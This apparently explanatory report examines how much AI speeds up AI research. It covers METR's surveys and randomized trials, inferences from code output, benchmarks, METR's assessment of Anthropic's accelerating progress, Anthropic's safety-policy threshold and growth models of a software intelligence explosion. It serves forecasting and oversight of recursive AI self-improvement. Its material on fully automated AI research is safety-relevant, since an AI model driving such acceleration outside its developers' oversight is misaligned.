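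Respondents often gave noticeably inconsistent answers to two of the value questions. The first was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the past month's, and the second was what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

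Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may like AI more than their colleagues do. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. Knowing METR's research on how people misjudge their own speed might have made them better calibrated, or too sceptical. METR advises companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity, because they have less reason to overrate their own work.

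### Taking AI away at random

The scepticism among METR's staff goes back to an experiment from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown applies to the models of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described it at the time as a snapshot. An agent's code for some of the same tasks often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, as in METR's later study of AI-written fixes. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Looking back, respondents to METR's 2026 survey still credited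 AI with a 1.3x gain in March 2025, midway through the trial. They were mostly different people doing different work, but the contrast with the measured slowdown is a reason to discount self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, which METR (2026) considers unreliable and probably too low.

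The trial failed because developers had come to depend on AI. Some wouldn't take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each, so the whole list takes 73 hours instead of 100. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no gain.

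METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the people it most needed. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive trials, or having each person work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even more likely to refuse to join.

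Work logs are an easier substitute. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. This method covers only tasks that people chose to use AI for, so it leaves out the work where AI didn't help. It also measures time, so it has the same problem as the ten-minute chart.

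### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase implies, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the analysis.

Kwa starts from a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

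Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else a researcher produces, and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, output grows by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and coding at half of a researcher's time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The answer depends heavily on *β*, which Kwa fixes at 0.5 while admitting substantial uncertainty. The same formula gives an uplift of 2 if coding takes a third of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it takes 70%.

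It depends much less on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A low value means that extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and a high value means that either can replace the other. In each case, Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
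|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, AI makes coding so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other work. In the bottom row, AI speeds up coding less, but researchers spend almost all their time on it. In both rows, researchers produce eight times as much code and the uplift is close to 3. A company could tell which row it was in from how its researchers now divide their time.

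The eightfold rise in lines of code also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. Suppose every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if writing code took no time, researchers could only double that other work by spending all their time on it, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. But a sceptic could argue that other work is a bottleneck and that researchers are producing a lot of code that does little for research, and the line count alone can't settle which explanation is right.

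Kwa takes several versions of that worry seriously. One is that AI may help most with the code that matters least. If it speeds up high-stakes code far less than routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Another is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2.

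AI also writes code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. Redwood Research had made a similar point in October 2025, guessing that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit, so the quality of approved code would have had to drop a lot. The objection is fair for sloppy code, but a well-made diagram can pass review and still add almost nothing to research.

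These effects multiply. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has almost no value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls from 2.83x to 1.6x. A 1.3x speed-up in everything besides coding would instead raise the uplift from 2.83x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute.

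### Research tasks with a score

Researchers can give every model the same benchmark task, so they don't have to rely on guesses or reluctant volunteers. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Chan and colleagues judge from several such sources that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

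Some of these tests have become too easy. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. In another test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean real training runs could go 52 times faster.

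In a larger trial that came closer to real research, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

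Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in autumn 2026, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Models also do worse against good human decisions. Anthropic tested whether models could suggest a better next step than the researcher at moments in research sessions where the researcher had gone off course. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

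A benchmark score is evidence of what AI could take over, but it doesn't show how much time researchers used to spend on that kind of task. A model that can make training code run 52 times faster helps little at a company where people rarely worked on speeding up that code.

### A checklist for a claimed uplift

Four questions uncover most of the problems with a figure such as "our researchers are four times as productive".

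- **Who was asked?** Enthusiasts answer surveys and avoid trials, so they push survey results up and trial results down. Engineers may also gain more than the research leads who decide what to test.
- **Compared with what?** "Without AI" and "with last year's AI" give very different answers. A company that has gone from an uplift of 2 to one of 3 has gained 50%, and someone who adds a new 3x to an old trend counts most of it twice.
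- **On which tasks?** A gain on the tasks people hand to AI is larger than the gain across their whole week, which includes the tasks they keep.
- **In time or in value?** Hours saved on work that nobody would otherwise have done are not progress.

The table applies these questions to the main estimates. A figure below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

| Estimate | Who | Compared with | Tasks | Unit |
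|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Working without any AI | Projects they would have done anyway | Output, by their own estimate |
| 3x | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | The same tasks without AI | Tasks they did with AI available | Time, by their own estimate |
| 1.4x to 2x | The same 349 workers | Equally valuable work without AI | All their work | Value, by their own estimate |
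| About 2.5x | Anthropic's code contributors, mid-2026 | Code output before coding agents | Coding, with other work unchanged | Value, inferred from lines of code |
| 0.84x | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Randomly chosen tasks without AI | Tasks in their own projects | Time, as recorded |

Only the last row comes from an experiment, and it is the oldest. Nobody has published a randomized trial of researchers at a leading AI company.

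## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Labor uplift measures how much more work researchers get done, but the models they build may not improve any faster. Forecasters can check this by comparing test scores over time, which doesn't rely on people's own sense of their productivity. The comparison gives the pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve per year relative to an earlier period.

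The usual method is to plot a company's scores by date, fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first. If a company's best score rose by 10 points in the year before some date and by 19 points in the year after it, the pace is 1.9 times what it was. The ratio doesn't identify the cause, because more chips, more staff, a new training method or help from AI could each make the later line steeper.

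### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest attempt at this measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

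Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The Associated Press summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

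### What the scores can support

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions used to build the scale. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that the assumption that mattered most was how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

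That assumption matters because the newest models all sit near the top of the scale, where few tasks are hard enough to separate them. Suppose a new model passes ten tasks that its predecessor failed. If those tasks are all about equally hard, the new model may be only slightly better. If they range from hard to extremely hard, it is much better. The slope of the line differs between the two cases even though the scores are the same. Lewis's objection to capability scales applies here, and the problem is worse because Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard tasks. At the low end of METR's range, there is almost no acceleration.

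When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Results from unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview, with Anthropic otherwise progressing at its old rate, could also explain the results from public models alone. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, and made a lasting change look more likely than a single leap.

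A forecaster needs to know whether the rate of progress rose or progress jumped once. In the example above, the company could have gained 19 points in a year because its rate rose to 19 points a year, or because it jumped 9 points once and kept improving by 10 points a year. Its score after one year is the same either way, but after two years it would have gained 38 points in the first case and 29 in the second.

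### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If AI did cause 80% of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old rate if the overall pace has risen by 30%, 1.8 times if it has doubled, and 2.6 times if it has tripled.

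The interviews show how AI could have this effect without doing research alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

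In other interviews, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026, so it requires AI's contribution to have grown while that of the other factors shrank.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, proposes an alternative explanation. It links the ECI's faster growth since 2024 to the introduction of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents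 were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training a year later.

The public scores fit this explanation well. It matches METR's account of late 2025 but differs on what has kept the pace high since then. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell which account is right, but later scores could help. If reasoning training explains the change, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI help explains it, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper as the agents improve, and OpenAI's should bend a second time.

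### What a reader can check

METR could not publish some of its evidence on this question because its agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions also include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

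Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a list of what made one company faster would be useful to its rivals. For the same reason, companies are least likely to release the best evidence about acceleration.

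Readers can therefore check only some of METR's claims. As nostalgebraist points out, the bend in Anthropic's line is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 depends on models that outsiders can't test. The 80% is METR's opinion, and METR says the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also had to use judgment in reading the hidden data, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations.

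METR disclosed several facts that affect how far readers can trust its judgment. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

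### From the pace of progress back to labor

Cotra explains in three steps why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first step separates algorithms from chips, because researchers can speed up only the algorithms' part of effective compute. At Kwa's growth rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 13 a year, with a factor of 2.6 from training compute and 5 from algorithms. At double the pace, effective compute would grow as much in one year as it now does in two, by a factor of 13 × 13, or 169. Training compute would still contribute only a factor of 2.6, so algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of 65. Since 65 is about 5 raised to the power 2.6, algorithms would have to improve 2.6 times as fast as before.

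The general formula is

pace = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*)

where *a* is how many times faster algorithms improve and *s* is the share of the old progress that came from algorithms, measured in logarithms. For the pace to double, *a* must be 1 + 1/*s*. This gives 3 if algorithms supplied half of the old progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. (The calculation treats index points as proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. If they aren't, a doubled slope on AECI doesn't mean doubled growth in effective compute.)

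The second step separates labor from experiment compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the same kind of formula that Kwa applied to code and other work:

*a* = *L*^α × *K*^(1−α)

Here *L* is research labor and *K* is experiment compute, each expressed as a multiple of what it would have been at the old pace. The exponent α sets how much labor matters. Because the two exponents add to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, while doubling only one raises it by less. Under this function, more labor always helps, however scarce compute becomes, which is open to dispute.

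If labor and compute matter equally, α is 0.5. With compute unchanged, the rate of algorithmic improvement is then proportional to the square root of labor, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.55, from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The same speedup then takes *a*^(1/0.55) times as much labor, or about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

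The table combines both steps, using Kwa's growth rates and assuming no extra experiment compute. METR said the figures in the first and last rows would not surprise it.

| Pace of progress | Speed at which algorithms improve | Labor uplift needed, α = 0.5 | Labor uplift needed, α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.2x | 2.0x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.7x | 2.5x |
| 1.9x | 2.4x | 5.9x | 5.0x |
| 2x | 2.6x | 6.7x | 5.7x |
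| 3x | 4.2x | 18x | 14x |

The uncertainty grows at each step in inferring labor uplift from the pace of progress. METR's range for the pace runs from 1.3 to 3, a factor of about 2.3, but the labor uplift at the bottom of the table is about seven or eight times the uplift at the top. Estimates of uplift made this way are therefore likely to be very rough.

Cotra's third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips roughly made up for this, and progress stayed steady. When algorithms improve faster, researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep rising to maintain the faster pace.

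Suppose that each year of progress at the old pace doubles the labor needed for the next advance, and that the company's usual growth has just kept up with this. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, the labor needed rises 5.7-fold in a year. Usual growth covers a factor of 2, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.8. An uplift of 6x at the start would then have to reach 10x after six months and 17x after a year. Cotra estimates that the uplift is now about 10x, after several months of faster progress, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

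That estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls were also about speed, and people report larger gains in speed than in value.

Estimates from other evidence are much lower. Kwa's central figure of 2.5x, inferred from lines of code, falls in the 1.4x row of the table. It covers only coding agents and comes from the second quarter of 2026, so newer models and help with other work could explain part of the gap. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, then those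 estimates were too low, uplift has risen very quickly, or something besides labor has grown.

### Whether research compute deserves part of the credit

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the missing input is experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't show how much experiment compute Anthropic used. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy or free up more chips for testing them. One of METR's interviewees said code was no longer a bottleneck, and only ideas and compute were.

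In Tadepalli's model, when labor becomes more productive, a company does best to increase experiment compute by the same factor, as long as using more chips doesn't raise their price. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.6 times as productive. If compute stays the same, algorithms improve 2.6^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. If compute also grows 2.6-fold, they improve 2.6 times as fast, which is enough to double the overall pace. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

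The argument also helps reconcile the estimates. If experiment compute kept up with labor, an uplift of 2.6 would be enough to double the pace at the start, which is close to Kwa's 2.5. The required uplift would still rise over time as progress came to need harder ideas, but Anthropic's researchers would not have to be working ten times faster.

The argument's weak point is the price of compute. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both options probably get more expensive as it adds more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's part of the split would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Slowness in moving chips could also explain an 80% share, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third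 of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading companies watch their allocation of compute so closely.

Those replies assume that Anthropic did what the model recommends. Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from the company's incentives rather than its records. If Anthropic published how much compute it has used for experiments since 2024, readers could check whether the increase happened.

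METR also has a possible defense that needs no data, which Tadepalli considers. If the extra compute was worth using only because AI had produced more ideas to test, AI caused both parts of the gain, and METR may have counted it that way. That approach is about what would have happened if Anthropic had never had its AI tools. Tadepalli's figure of 44% is closer to describing what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the tools but not used more compute for experiments. The second question matters more to a government deciding whether to limit research compute, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favors such limits. It also matters to a forecaster, because an acceleration that depends on a growing supply of chips can end when the supply stops growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over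 the next year.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

The dispute over causes also affects Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. The policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

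Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable conclusion, but a close call. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's figure, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.8, which is well within the error of a full doubling. Tadepalli's figure of 44% gives a factor of 1.44, or 1.88 even if the total pace had tripled. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was fairly slow for Anthropic. The policy's test is harder because it uses the fastest sustained rate as the baseline.

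Anthropic's public statements about how much AI was speeding up research moved closer to a doubling between April and August. In April, the company described the speedup as "well short of" a doubling. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of that report and found it less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private version's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

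METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was about whether the models had crossed it.

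In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because either observation or expectation is enough. Anthropic did not say that its current models had doubled the pace, so the announcement is weaker support for METR's estimate than it first appears. It does show that the people with the most complete data expect AI to double it soon.

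## A growth equation for AI that improves AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace could keep rising, stay the same or fall back. Good gave no way to tell which, but growth economists have an equation for working it out. Most models of a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration driven by AI improving AI software without more or better chips, start from this equation.

### The equation and its symbols

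Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to go farther on a tank of fuel. *A* is the distance a car can go on one tank, *dA/dt* is the distance the engineers add each year, and *E* is the number of engineers. In AI, *A* is the quality of the software, for example how much work a company gets out of each chip, and *E* is research labor.

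The exponent λ sets how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many engineers add twice as much distance a year. If λ is 0.8, they add only about 1.7 times as much, because some of them test the same ideas or wait for one another.

The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The engineers start with easy fixes, such as lighter seats, and later have to redesign the engine. If β is 1, a team of constant size increases the distance the car can travel by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

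Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Every time *A* doubles, growth slows by a factor of 2^β unless the company adds labor. Bloom and colleagues (2020) documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. Jones explained steady progress by arguing that better technology had also let the population grow, which supplied the extra researchers.

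### When the software supplies the labor

A better car doesn't design the next one, but at a fully automated AI company, better software would. If an improvement halves the compute a model needs to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore make *E* proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of *A* now doubles research labor, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger, and forecasters express this as the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β.

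If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but its threshold is also 1.)

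It is easiest to justify making labor proportional to *A* when an improvement lets a company run more copies of its AI. A better training method instead makes each copy more capable, and Chan and colleagues admit that it may be wrong to treat this as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Ord says the model describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter and presumably would when that was more effective.

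### Seventeen months to ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The values of λ and β are averages of estimates for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% (1/1.31) as long as the one before.

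The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimated time software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The table compares this example with one in which λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.8. In the second case, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

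| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, r = 1.39 | Pace compared with the start | Months elapsed, r = 0.8 | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3x | 4.5 | 0.87x |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.3x | 15.6 | 0.66x |
| 6 | 15.2 | 5.1x | 39 | 0.44x |
| 9 | 17.3 | 11x | 75 | 0.29x |
| 20 | 18.9 | 220x | 454 | 0.06x |

With *r* at 0.8, progress never stops, but the 20 doublings that take 19 months in the first example take 38 years.

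In the first example, all the later doublings fit into the few weeks after the ninth. The total time for infinitely many is

4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months

The 30th doubling would take less than an hour and a half, and at 19 months software quality would be infinite. Nobody expects this to happen, because by then something the equation leaves out must have slowed progress, such as the time experiments need or the physical limits of computing. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 for this reason.

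Such a curve has misled forecasters before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1960 forecast by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of world population data. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month.

The 17 months also depend on several choices that *r* alone doesn't settle, including the value of λ. The ratio of λ to β, which is *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Jones's model normally caps λ at 1, whereas a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 0.8 and β were low enough to keep *r* at 1.39, reaching ten times the pace would take about 28 months.

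The table also assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every nine months. Starting from nine months instead of 4.5 would double every waiting time in the table.

The tenfold pace also applies only to software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from growing compute. On that assumption, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast if software improved ten times as fast and training compute kept growing at its old rate.

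### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company's models can produce in a day by the number needed to do a researcher's daily work. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On RE-Bench, the test that compares agents with human experts, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing the tokens per workday to be ten times higher or lower gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

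This would take all of OpenAI's capacity for running models and leave none for customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. An eight-hour run by a current model may not produce a day's worth of expert research, so a day of expert work could take many more tokens.

Even so, the workforce could grow quickly. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because chips have become cheaper. At those rates, a company could run 100 times as many automated researchers on the same budget after eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

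The 17-month example starts at today's pace and leaves out the arrival of this workforce. Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones would increase research labor about a thousandfold. If λ is 1.40, progress under the equation would immediately become 16,000 times faster.

That absurd result comes from using the model far outside the conditions economists built it for, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so unlimited labor would produce unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

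Phil Trammell makes a related argument in an article for Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results, and the usual models have no term for how well they could do this. Trammell proposes an alternative equation in which the current quality of the software limits the gain from extra labor, so a sudden increase in labor can't produce an equally sudden leap. This equation is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

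### Where the estimates of r come from

When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles once in a year and software quality doubles one and a half times, *r* is 1.5. It is hard to estimate *r* in practice because nobody has good measurements of software quality or research effort.

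Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its low end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

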